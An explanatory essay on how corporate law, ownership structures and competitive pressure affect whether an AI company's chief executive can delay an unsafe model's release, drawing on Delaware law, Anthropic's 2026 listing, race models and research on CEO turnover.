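# Institutional protections for executives who resist competitive pressure on safety

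## Who can remove a chief executive, and where competitive pressure comes from

Institutional protections are the rules, contracts, ownership structures and bodies that make it harder or more expensive to punish or remove an executive for a decision. They matter for safety whenever caution costs money. Suppose an AI company's safety team tells the chief executive that a new model is not safe enough to release, because it misbehaved in testing and nobody yet knows why. A rival will launch a comparable model next month. If she delays the release, she expects to lose customers, capital, staff or position to the rival, and this expected loss is competitive pressure. If she delays anyway, the people who bear the loss may want to replace her, and her successor could release the model within days.

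Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described something close to this choice to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that he saw this as a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

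On the day of Anthropic's record share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and said it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He had not yet had to bear any loss to keep that promise. Whether the company would keep it through an expensive delay depends partly on his resolve, meaning his willingness to bear personal and commercial loss for a commitment, and partly on who could replace him.

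### From shareholders to board to chief executive

Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so most of the relevant law is Delaware's. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute, in Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Under section 142, officers, including the chief executive, have no statutory tenure and serve for terms set by the bylaws or the board, until they resign or the company removes them. The state's guide to its corporate law, *The Delaware Way*, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary business decisions, along with long-term strategy.

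Under Delaware law, shareholders cannot fire a chief executive themselves. The Delaware Supreme Court has called it a "cardinal precept" that directors, rather than shareholders, manage the company, and a later opinion from the Delaware Courts repeats the phrase. Even a majority owner has to go through the board. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) covers a case in which a majority shareholder tried to install officers directly, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, would not allow it.

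Shareholders control the board's membership. They elect directors for one-year terms unless the company has chosen staggered terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Roven v. Cotter* (1988). Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director between elections, normally without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another, a rule for which Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* cites a 2010 ruling. A chief executive who is also a director can therefore lose the job at a board meeting but remain on the board.

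An owner who wants to punish the delay must therefore replace the directors and then have the new ones dismiss the chief executive. A credible threat to replace the directors may be enough.

### What directors owe, and what courts leave alone

Delaware directors owe the company and its stockholders loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's interests rather than their own. Care means informing themselves of what is material to a decision and reading management's information critically. Courts apply these duties through the business judgment rule, a set of presumptions in the directors' favour. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they decide with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it later looks foolish. A plaintiff who alleges carelessness generally has to show gross negligence. The company's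 charter can spare directors from paying damages even for gross negligence, but not for disloyalty.

A board that backs the delay is well protected under these rules. It has a report from its own safety team, and section 141(e) of the statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers and employees tell them. The board does not have to prove that the delay made money. In an ordinary corporation, though, the directors should be able to explain how the delay serves stockholders, since *The Delaware Way* ties loyalty to the legal and ethical course that produces the best outcome for stockholders. Directors can usually find such an explanation. Anthropic, for example, warned its own investors that a serious safety incident could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation.

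The business judgment rule also protects directors who read the same report, ask sensible questions and decide that the risk of releasing the model is acceptable. It does not protect directors who have the company break the law for profit or who fail to make a good-faith effort to see that it complies. That exception does not help the safety team where no law forbids the release.

Dismissing a chief executive is also a business judgment, so the presumption that protects a board when it supports a delay also protects it when it fires the executive who ordered the delay. The law therefore usually permits a costly delay but leaves the board free to dismiss the executive responsible for it.

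Other countries word the directors' duty differently. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns companies that adopt AI rather than those that develop it, compares versions from the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India. Some versions give directors more room to weigh employees' interests against profit, though the duty is rarely enforced, according to the paper. Broader wording lets a careful board cite more reasons for its decisions, but it does not entitle a chief executive to keep her post.

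### Where the pressure comes from

Rivals take customers, but they cannot dismiss anybody. Their success reaches a chief executive through the people on whom her company depends.

In a young company, the power to remove a chief executive lies mainly with the investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. Together these firms often hold most of the votes, and through the board they can influence the hiring and firing of senior management. If the company then grows more slowly than planned, it may have to raise money at a lower valuation (a "down round"), and the new investors may replace the board. This is the most direct way for a product delay to lead to a chief executive's removal. Founders have little defence once their stake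 has shrunk. At NetScaler, a start-up the paper cites, a single venture firm ended up with 60% of the company and the founder with 3%.

Lenders have no vote, but they can refuse the next loan or charge more for it. Some loans also give the lender a stake in the share price. Anthropic borrowed partly through convertible notes, which turn into shares, and a non-cash charge on those notes accounts for most of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

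AI developers' largest obligations are to suppliers of computing power. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and a full year at that rate would fall just short of the amount due. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives a lower total from the company's first filing, $475 billion over a decade, and adds that Anthropic cannot cancel most of it. One supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once all its capacity is running, according to the filing as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic would still owe that monthly charge if it held a model back.

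Such a company can afford a short delay. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale raised more. Amodei said that the listing strengthened the company's resolve by strengthening its finances, which is plausible for a delay of a month or a quarter. A long pause would be harder to afford, because the company has bought years of capacity in the expectation of growth.

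Customers add to this pressure when there are few of them. Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic reports that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, both have other ties to Anthropic. SpaceXAI also supplies it with computing power, and Microsoft and five other technology companies together bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. A chief executive who disappoints such a partner may upset a customer and a shareholder at once.

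Pressure from staff is more personal, because many hold much of their wealth in the company's shares. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, which left most of their holdings exposed to later price changes. Employees can also leave for a rival, and a threat to leave together can sway a board, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Employees who think their company is too reckless can make the same threat.

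Governments buy and regulate AI systems, and they can push companies toward more caution or less. One official may want a stronger model sooner, or with fewer limits on its use, while another demands more tests. Governments rarely need a say in who runs the company, because contracts and permissions give them enough leverage.

These pressures would ease if rivals slowed down too, but no single company can arrange that. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Companies use prospectuses to list risks, so the second claim may be slightly overstated. The first fits the position of the chief executive with the unsafe model, who bears the consequences of her delay whether or not anyone follows her.

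### What makes removal harder

Severance and employment contracts are the most common protection. They promise an executive money if the company dismisses her, or limit the grounds on which it can dismiss her without paying. The board can still remove her, but doing so costs the company more.

A staggered board slows shareholders who want to replace the directors. Section 141(d) of the Delaware statute lets a company divide its directors into up to three classes, with one class standing for election each year. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. With three equal classes, a hostile shareholder has to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority.

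Supervoting shares give their holders, usually founders, far more votes than their economic stake would. A founder with most of the votes chooses the directors who could dismiss him.

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The test is lenient, since an informed and disinterested decision passes unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balance, so being harmed by an unsafe model does not give someone a claim under this provision.

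A July 2026 ruling made public benefit corporation (PBC) status more useful to boards. When control of an ordinary Delaware corporation is for sale, the *Revlon* doctrine requires directors to seek the highest price. Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC in change of control* (2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook declined to apply that standard to a PBC. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), he declined because he found maximising price inconsistent with the directors' balancing duty. On that reasoning, a PBC's directors could reject the highest bidder because it planned to scrap the company's safety work. The ruling protects the directors, who can still replace the chief executive as freely as any other board can.

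Control by a trust or foundation changes who picks the directors. A Delaware charter can let one class of shares elect certain directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. If a trust with no financial interest holds the class, investors can neither elect those directors nor remove them without cause. Anthropic has given such a trust the power to elect a majority of its board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

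### Whom a protection protects

People arguing about these devices often confuse three situations that need different remedies. In the case discussed so far, the chief executive resists the pressure and needs protection from a board or owners who do not. In the second, she reads the safety team's report and decides to release anyway. She then needs restraint, and whatever makes her hard to remove also makes her harder to restrain. In the third, the board wants the delay and the chief executive does not. The directors already have the legal power to overrule or dismiss her, but they may lack protection of their own against shareholders, staff and customers who take her side.

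Supervoting shares can leave investors able to pressure a founder but unable to remove him. A founder who holds them can delay an unsafe model even if every other investor objects. The shares give the same protection to a founder who ignores the safety team. This is called entrenchment, which means that nobody can remove an executive even for bad conduct or poor results. If the board tries to stop the founder, he can replace the directors at the next election, or sooner.

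A staggered board protects directors rather than the executive, so she benefits only while they agree with her. It also protects directors who want to overrule her, since angry shareholders need longer to unseat them. If the board and the executive are both careless, it delays shareholders who want to replace them with more careful people. Severance has a weaker effect in every case. It reduces the financial loss for an executive fired for being cautious, but it also pays a reckless one unless her contract excludes the conduct for which the board dismissed her.

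Trust control comes closest to serving all three purposes, since trustees can support a careful executive, remove a careless one, or back a board in a dispute. To do any of this, they have to know what is happening inside the company and be willing to act against simultaneous pressure from investors, suppliers and staff.

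## Why companies replace executives who hold back, in theory and in the laboratory

A board that dismisses its chief executive for delaying a model's release usually wants a successor who will release it. If the successor does, the executive has lost her job, the release has been delayed by only a few days, and somebody less careful will make the company's next decision. She might do more good by releasing this model and keeping her post for a more important dispute. This reasoning, known as the replacement argument, can explain why a conscientious executive gives way, but an executive who never meant to resist can also use it as an excuse.

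The argument applies to companies as well as to executives. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates both cases with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. If he tried to shut the company down, it argues, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him with someone who "prefers to keep the money flowing". If OpenAI did close, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or some other developer would build the dangerous system instead. The supplement concludes that no plan for avoiding catastrophe should depend on a company head's consent, and that governments should agree on a global halt.

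That conclusion concerns the permanent closure of a company, which owners have strong reason to resist. The argument is weaker for a delay of a few weeks or months. Dismissing an executive takes time, partly because the directors have to find a successor, so a short delay may be over before anyone can cancel it. Dismissal also harms the company, which may owe severance, lose senior staff and face months of distraction. A board that would fire an executive over a year's delay may therefore tolerate a delay of a month.

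Dismissing an executive also draws attention, because employees, customers and regulators will ask why she left. If they learn that she refused to release a model that had failed its tests, her successor will find it awkward to release the same model the following week. But the board can give a different reason, and she may have signed an agreement that keeps her quiet.

How much a rival's launch reduces the benefit of the delay depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from a flaw in the model's own training, the rival's model may not have that flaw, and the delay prevents harm that the rival would not have caused. If any model that capable would be dangerous, and the rival launches next month, the delay protects the public for a month at most.

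### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows how an executive's resolve and her protection interact. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that the executive wants to delay a release by D months. With probability p, the owners have her replaced and her successor cancels the delay at once. Losing the job costs her L, measured in whatever units she uses to weigh her own losses. Let w be the amount of such loss that she would accept to gain one month of delay, so that a higher w means stronger resolve. If she tries, she can expect (1 − p)D months of delay and a personal loss of pL. She therefore delays if

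w(1 − p)D > pL.

Suppose an executive is considering a three-month delay and would suffer a personal loss of 4 if the owners replaced her. If they would replace her with probability 0.7, she will try to delay only if her w is at least about 3.1. If protection reduces that probability to 0.1, a w of 0.15 is enough.

| Weight on each month of delay (w) | Expected delay at p = 0.7 | Expected delay at p = 0.1 |
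|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 months | 2.7 months |
| 1 | None, because she does not try | 2.7 months |
| 0 | None | None |

The executive with a w of 5 tries to delay in either company. At p = 0.7 she still achieves only 0.9 months on average, and a w of 50 would not increase this, because w affects only whether she tries. Once she tries, the average delay depends on the chance that she is replaced. Protection makes the largest difference to the executive with a w of 1, who cares about safety but would not give up her job for a delay that probably fails.

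The calculation makes the pessimistic assumption that the successor acts at once. If replacing her takes a month, the company delays for a month even if she is replaced. Expected delay at p = 0.7 then rises from 0.9 to 1.6 months, and the w she needs falls from 3.1 to 1.75. The calculation also oversimplifies by treating p as fixed, since owners are more likely to act against a long and expensive delay than a short one.

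An executive with a w of 0 releases the model whatever her protection. Suppose her board is more careful and wants to replace her with someone who will delay the release for three months. Without protection, the board succeeds with probability 0.7, which gives an expected delay of 2.1 months. If the same protection entrenches her, reducing the board's chance of removing her to 0.1, the expected delay falls to 0.3 months. Protection adds 1.8 months of delay when a determined executive faces impatient owners and removes 1.8 months when an indifferent executive faces a careful board, so on these figures it helps only if the first conflict is more common. Competitive pressure generally makes that likely, but it may not be true at a company whose founder is its most impatient member.

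### How takeovers punish a delay

The illustration does not explain why owners would want to replace an executive whose caution is good for the company. One possible reason is that they cannot tell caution from failure. Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, modelled a company whose stockholders cannot be sure whether earnings are low because the business is bad or because its managers are spending on something that will pay off later. The share price may therefore fall below what the company is worth, which lets a buyer take it over cheaply.

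Suppose a company is worth $100 a share, but a weak quarter lowers its price to $70. A buyer offers $80, the shareholders accept because that is more than the market price, and the new owner replaces the chief executive. A chief executive who foresees this will cut long-term spending to keep current profits up. Even an unselfish one has reason to do so, because the shareholders also lose when they sell shares worth $100 for $80.

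In Stein's account, the size of the problem depends on shareholders' beliefs and attitudes, how much inside information potential buyers of the company have, and how much managers care about keeping control. The shareholders' views matter a good deal for safety because an executive may find it hard to justify a delay to them. She could show them the test results that led to it, but publishing those results might help rivals or attackers, or alarm customers. She may therefore have to ask investors to trust her without seeing the results, when her figures look worst.

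Preventing takeovers would not remove all the pressure. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a second model, in which managers can sacrifice good investments to raise current earnings even when the stock market sees through the practice. Suppose that every company with a true profit of $95 million brings forward $5 million from later years and reports $100 million. Investors know this and correctly read $100 million as $95 million. If one manager refuses and reports $95 million, investors read it as $90 million because they cannot see that she is the exception. She therefore loses by stopping alone, even though all the managers would be better off if they stopped together.

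Both models concern spending that eventually benefits shareholders. Some safety work does this, for example by preventing an accident that would have ruined the company. Other safety work protects outsiders who will never pay for it, and even fully informed shareholders might object to the cost.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called what happens in that case "amoral drift". Imagine a company worth $100 a share if it avoids harming the public and $110 if it does not. A buyer who does not mind the harm offers $105. Each small shareholder may dislike the buyer's plans, but her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she sells for the extra $5, and so do the others. The company ends up with the owner who cares least, even though most of its previous owners cared. The replacement argument therefore applies to shareholders as well as executives.

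After the OpenAI board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in 2023, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (2023), he wrote that a watertight defence against the drift might be possible but that no corporate planner had yet found one. He thought that a company serious about a social purpose had to limit the power of both investors and executives, and that its directors needed an incentive to pursue that purpose, which independence alone would not give them. He expected good governance to help for a while, but thought governments would inevitably have to regulate catastrophic risk. A trust that holds the votes for most of the board, or a public benefit corporation whose directors may turn down the highest bidder, closes some of the routes that Hart and Zingales had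 in mind.

### A race in which nobody can be fired

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) mathematically models teams competing to build the first transformative AI system. The model does not include owners. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that its system works safely. If it does not, there is a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards losing as no better than a disaster.

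Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower does better by overtaking when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore takes precautions only up to Δ/e, because any more would tempt the follower to cut corners and win.

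With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead, the safety level rises to 0.5 when enmity is 0.4, and to 1, meaning full precautions, once enmity falls to 0.2. Adding teams can increase the danger, because the gap between the top two tends to shrink as others join. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

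The e in this result is the follower's, so by the same algebra even a leader who does not mind losing cannot safely go above Δ/e, because a less careful follower would then win the race. That is a serious problem for any scheme that works by protecting executives. The leader in this model cuts corners even though nobody in it can lose her job. Job security removes her personal reason for giving way, but her strategic reason remains until she has a longer lead, a less hostile rival, or an agreement with that rival that both can check.

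The model exaggerates the dilemma for most real decisions. It assumes one race with one winner and a single disaster that affects everyone, but companies release AI models every few months, and a company that comes second with one can come first with the next. The model also assumes that its leader knows exactly how far ahead she is. A real executive who is unsure of her lead may cut more corners than she needs to, or may use the rival's progress to justify a release she already wanted.

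### Whether people use the excuse

Laboratory experiments can test some of the behaviour that these theories assume. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) describes the experiments closest to a board choosing an executive. In three experiments, participants called principals repeatedly divided money between themselves and a recipient. Some principals divided the money themselves, while others hired agents to do it and could look for a different agent in a later round. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

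Principals could get agents to act selfishly without ordering them to, by hiring those who shared little. This gave agents who wanted work a reason to share little. A board could do the same by repeatedly choosing chief executive candidates who promise to move faster, even if its directors never tell a chief executive to ignore the safety team and sincerely dislike the idea.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied whether people act more selfishly when they can tell themselves that somebody else would do the same thing in their place. In a working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that participants did not use this excuse where a social norm marked the selfish action as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no such norm and another participant could otherwise do so. In the published version (2023), which has the same title,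 they were more cautious and wrote only that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

In a preliminary draft, *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) found that the excuse does change behaviour. They surveyed 2,414 people chosen to represent the German population and offered each of them three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris, which emits 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a €110 train ride, which emits 24. The purchases were hypothetical, but the researchers gave one choice real consequences for a randomly selected fifth of participants, either by paying them the price difference or by donating to a charity that cuts emissions by the equivalent amount.

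One group read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. This group made more selfish choices than the other participants, especially about travel and clothing, and also thought such choices were more common. To measure the value of guilt in euros, Danzer and Holzmann lowered the price of the flight in steps and recorded when people switched to it. The excuse reduced the saving people needed before choosing the dirtier option.

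Another group read that the seat might stay empty if they did not fly, and this excuse led to the most selfish choices of all. People at an AI company can easily make the same excuse. By the time the safety team reports, the company has paid to train the model and owes money for the computers that would run it, so holding the model back looks like waste. The replacement excuse requires guessing what a successor or a rival would do, whereas anyone in the company can see the unused capacity.

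The results on social norms conflict. Danzer and Holzmann point to a 2024 study by Ziegler and colleagues, who found that moral behaviour broke down completely in an experimental market where replacement was possible. Participants acted in ways they agreed were wrong. Everyone in the industry could therefore agree that releasing unsafe models is wrong and still release them. Most safety decisions are also harder to judge than the choices in these experiments. Directors who would never knowingly approve a dangerous release may honestly disagree about whether a test result shows that a model is dangerous.

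### Whether competition makes people behave worse

The excuse experiments test one feature of competition. A larger body of research examines whether competition itself makes people less moral, beginning with a 2013 experiment in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants €10 to let a laboratory mouse die. About 46% of those who decided alone accepted, compared with about 76% of those who traded in a market with several buyers and sellers. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later replicated the difference, but noted that the market participants had decided repeatedly and the individuals only once. When they added treatments to separate the two influences, they found that repetition, not the market, caused the difference.

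If that is right, it matters for executives because they seldom refuse only once. An executive who holds back a model in March will face a similar decision in June, when the pressure is greater and everyone is less patient. But the experiment compared only a few rounds in a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about how people change over years in a job.

The disagreement about mice came partly from the choice of experimental design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much such choices matter. They invited research teams to design an online experiment with one competitive and one non-competitive condition. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, and the organisers chose 50 at random. Of those 50 teams, 45 delivered working software. In total, 18,123 people took part, about 400 for each design.

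The designs differed widely. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores. Those in the competitive group earned an extra £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent, so lying helped them win. In another, the fastest of 25 people at a tedious task won £10, and then everyone decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

Huber and colleagues pooled the results and found that competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was about −0.09 in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the non-competitive condition would behave better than one from the competitive condition about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

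Results varied widely across the 45 designs. In the more standardised of the two analyses, four designs showed a statistically significant negative effect and one showed a significant positive effect. A researcher who ran just one design could expect a result anywhere between −0.48 and 0.31. The average effect is also somewhat fragile. It shrank to about −0.07 after Huber and colleagues allowed for four designs in which people had dropped out of the two conditions at different rates. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly did not show a clear negative effect on its own.

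The 26 designs most relevant to the replacement argument are those in which bad behaviour improves a participant's chance of winning, as careless releases might for a company. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the results of these designs differed from those of the other 19, but they warned that the comparison had little statistical power.

The replacement argument could still be right even though the average effect is this small. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random and measured how competition changed their conduct, but companies do not choose executives at random. If boards prefer the candidate who promises the earliest release, executives as a group can become less careful without any of them changing their views. The delegation experiment allowed for that kind of selection, which may be why its effect was so much larger.

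None of these experiments reproduces a boardroom. Participants risked a few pounds or euros, usually against strangers, and no one could lose a career. The principals who hired agents were dividing their own money, while directors manage other people's money and owe them legal duties. Directors also discuss a decision for hours, keep minutes that a court may read, and know that newspapers will name them if the model causes harm. These differences could make directors more careful than the participants. But directors could also be less careful, because a board votes as a group and each director can believe that the majority would have gone ahead without her. She may also have far more money at stake than anyone in a laboratory.

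### What financial executives said they would do

A survey of working executives avoids the small stakes of laboratory experiments, but it depends on honest answers. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). They found that 78% would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth, though most described the amount as small. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value.

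These answers support Stein's picture of managers who knowingly damage the company's long-term prospects to avoid reporting a bad quarter. Safety work is an easy target for the same cuts because its costs appear in this quarter's accounts, while its benefit is usually a prevented accident, which nobody sees.

However, the survey was about profits, and an executive who would cut the advertising budget to meet a target might refuse to cut safety tests. Many respondents were also worried about the share price and their reputation with investors rather than dismissal. Their answers make it plausible that executives yield to pressure before anyone threatens them, which would not appear in records of who lost their jobs.

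## What the records of CEO turnover show

Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive. The board does not want to publicize a dispute and the executive has a reputation to protect, so both usually prefer to attribute the departure to retirement or family reasons. To measure how risky it is for an executive to hold back a product, researchers must therefore first work out which departures were dismissals.

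### Telling a dismissal from a retirement

Many researchers classify CEO departures as forced or voluntary using a procedure that the finance scholar Robert Parrino published in 1997. A departure counts as forced if the press reports that the company fired the executive, or that she left under pressure or over policy differences. If the press reports none of these and she is under 60, her departure still counts as forced unless the company cites death, ill health or another job, or announces her retirement at least six months ahead. Researchers then reclassify a departure as voluntary if the press gives a convincing, unrelated reason for it, or if she stays on as chair.

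Suppose a board removes a chief executive because she delayed an unsafe AI model, and the company announces that she wants more time with her family. The procedure will probably count her departure as forced if she is 52, but if she is 62 it will count it as voluntary unless a newspaper reports the dispute. The data would not record the model's role in either case.

The age rule hides many departures. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoided it by asking how many chief executives would have stayed if results had been good. The 2020 manuscript of their paper explains the method. Let P(other) be the yearly chance that an executive leaves for reasons unrelated to results, and P(perf) the chance that poor results cause her to leave. If the two are independent, the total chance of leaving is

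P(turn) = P(other) + P(perf) − P(other) × P(perf),

which rearranges to

P(perf) = (P(turn) − P(other)) / (1 − P(other)).

Jenter and Lewellen estimated P(other) from the tenth of companies with the best share returns, assuming that no chief executive there left because of poor results. About 7.7% of those chief executives left each year, compared with 18.7% in the worst tenth, so P(perf) for the worst tenth is (0.187 − 0.077) / 0.923, or about 12%. Across all companies, P(perf) averaged 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even at the best companies, gave 6.4% a year, or 55% of all departures. Under Parrino's procedure, the rate of forced departures was only 3.0% a year in a slightly smaller sample of the same companies.

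The new measure has its own drawback for studying safety. If a board fires an executive for her caution while the share price is high, her departure looks unrelated to results. If the board waits until the delay caused by her caution has hurt the share price, her departure looks the same as that of an executive who ran the company badly.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Dismissal is uncommon by any of these measures. The economist Lucian Taylor put the rate at 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). Even at a constant 3% a year, only about a quarter of chief executives would be dismissed within ten years.

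Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, modelled boards that gradually learn how able their chief executive is and incur a cost if they replace that person. The model matched the actual firing rate only if the average board behaved as if a replacement would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of that figure to entrenchment rather than to any real cost, and estimated that removing the entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3% if nothing else changed. He added that shareholders may knowingly accept some entrenchment to attract a talented executive.

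If Taylor is right, the average chief executive already has a good deal of protection, however she uses it. But he inferred the $200 million figure by fitting his model to a low count of dismissals. If some apparent retirements were really dismissals, boards are less reluctant to fire chief executives than the figure implies.

Jenter and Lewellen's findings suggest that long service protects executives less than researchers had thought. The annual rate of forced departures fell from 4.6% in an executive's second year to 1.0% after year 16, but much of that fall reflects the age rule used to classify departures as forced. The rate of departures caused by poor performance fell only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Founders were no safer. Each year, 7.9% of them left because of poor performance, compared with 6.9% of other chief executives, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

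They also found that boards reacted to results from the last three or four years and paid little attention to older ones. A chief executive with a decade of success behind her cannot count on it to protect her job during an expensive delay. She may even lose her job over events outside the company. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, examined 875 forced departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards were significantly more likely to fire chief executives when their whole industry did badly. If boards blame executives for an industry slump, an executive cannot be confident that her board will recognize a safety delay as the reason for a weak year. That fits Stein's theory that outsiders mistake worthwhile spending for failure.

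Recent headlines about record turnover refer to all departures, including planned retirements. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* counted 234 departures in 2025 at companies in the world's main share indices, a record and 16% more than in 2024. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* counted 101 in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the lowest first-half total in nine years.

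About one in nine chief executives of the 1,500 largest listed companies in the United States left in 2025, the highest rate since at least 2010, according to Hindustan Times' *Companies Are Replacing CEOs in Record Numbers—and They’re Getting Younger*. The rate was about the same between 1993 and 2011, when Jenter and Lewellen's full sample of similar companies had 3,521 changes of chief executive in 31,652 executive-years. A broader American count, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital CEO exits up nearly 6% year over year*, fell by 5% in the first eleven months of 2025. These figures don't show that boards have become quicker to fire chief executives, though the recruiters who compile such figures often think they have.

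### Spending on social responsibility

No large study cited here follows executives who delayed a product for safety. The nearest evidence concerns corporate social responsibility, meaning spending on employees, communities, the environment and similar causes. *Higher Highs and Lower Lows* (Hubbard, Christensen and Graffin, 2017) examines whether such spending affects a chief executive's chance of losing her job, using 2,298 company-years of data from 441 Fortune 500 companies from 2003 to 2008.

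Hubbard and his co-authors measured responsibility with scores from KLD, a firm that rated companies for investors. They subtracted the weaknesses KLD recorded from the strengths in five areas: employees, community, diversity, environment and product. To identify dismissals, they read newspaper coverage of 339 changes of chief executive. They counted as dismissals reported firings, sudden resignations for poor performance or vague personal reasons, early retirements during bad times, and departures before age 64 in which the executive also left the board. Their analysis included 98 dismissals, or 4.3% of company-years.

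The responsibility score changed how strongly dismissal depended on the company's share return relative to its industry in the previous year, but it did not predict dismissal by itself. The table gives the estimated yearly chance of dismissal. Low and high scores are one standard deviation below and above the average, about six KLD points apart.

| Share return relative to industry | Low responsibility score | High responsibility score |
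|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | 4.82% | 14.7% |
| One standard deviation below average | 4.15% | 7.64% |
| One standard deviation above average | 3.05% | 1.42% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 2.60% | about 0.5% |

The last figure follows from the 81% reduction that the paper reports. The paper prints that figure as 0.050%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

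Hubbard and his co-authors think directors judge a chief executive mainly on financial results and use her other spending to interpret them. If results are good, the spending makes her look like someone who can satisfy everybody, but if they are bad, directors conclude from it that she neglected the shareholders.

The 14.7% figure applies only to companies that trailed their industry by about 59 percentage points in a year. If returns followed a normal distribution, only about 52 of the 2,298 company-years would be that bad. A simpler comparison gives a much smaller difference. Among companies with below-median returns, boards dismissed 6.6% of chief executives where responsibility scores were above the median and 5.2% where they were below it. Among companies with above-median returns, the figures were 2.5% and 2.8%.

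The pattern is nonetheless fairly robust. It remained when the researchers controlled for the executive's age and shareholding and the company's takeover defences. It also remained when they compared each company with itself over time, though that test could use only the 90 companies that had dismissed someone. As expected, it disappeared when they replaced dismissals with 141 voluntary departures.

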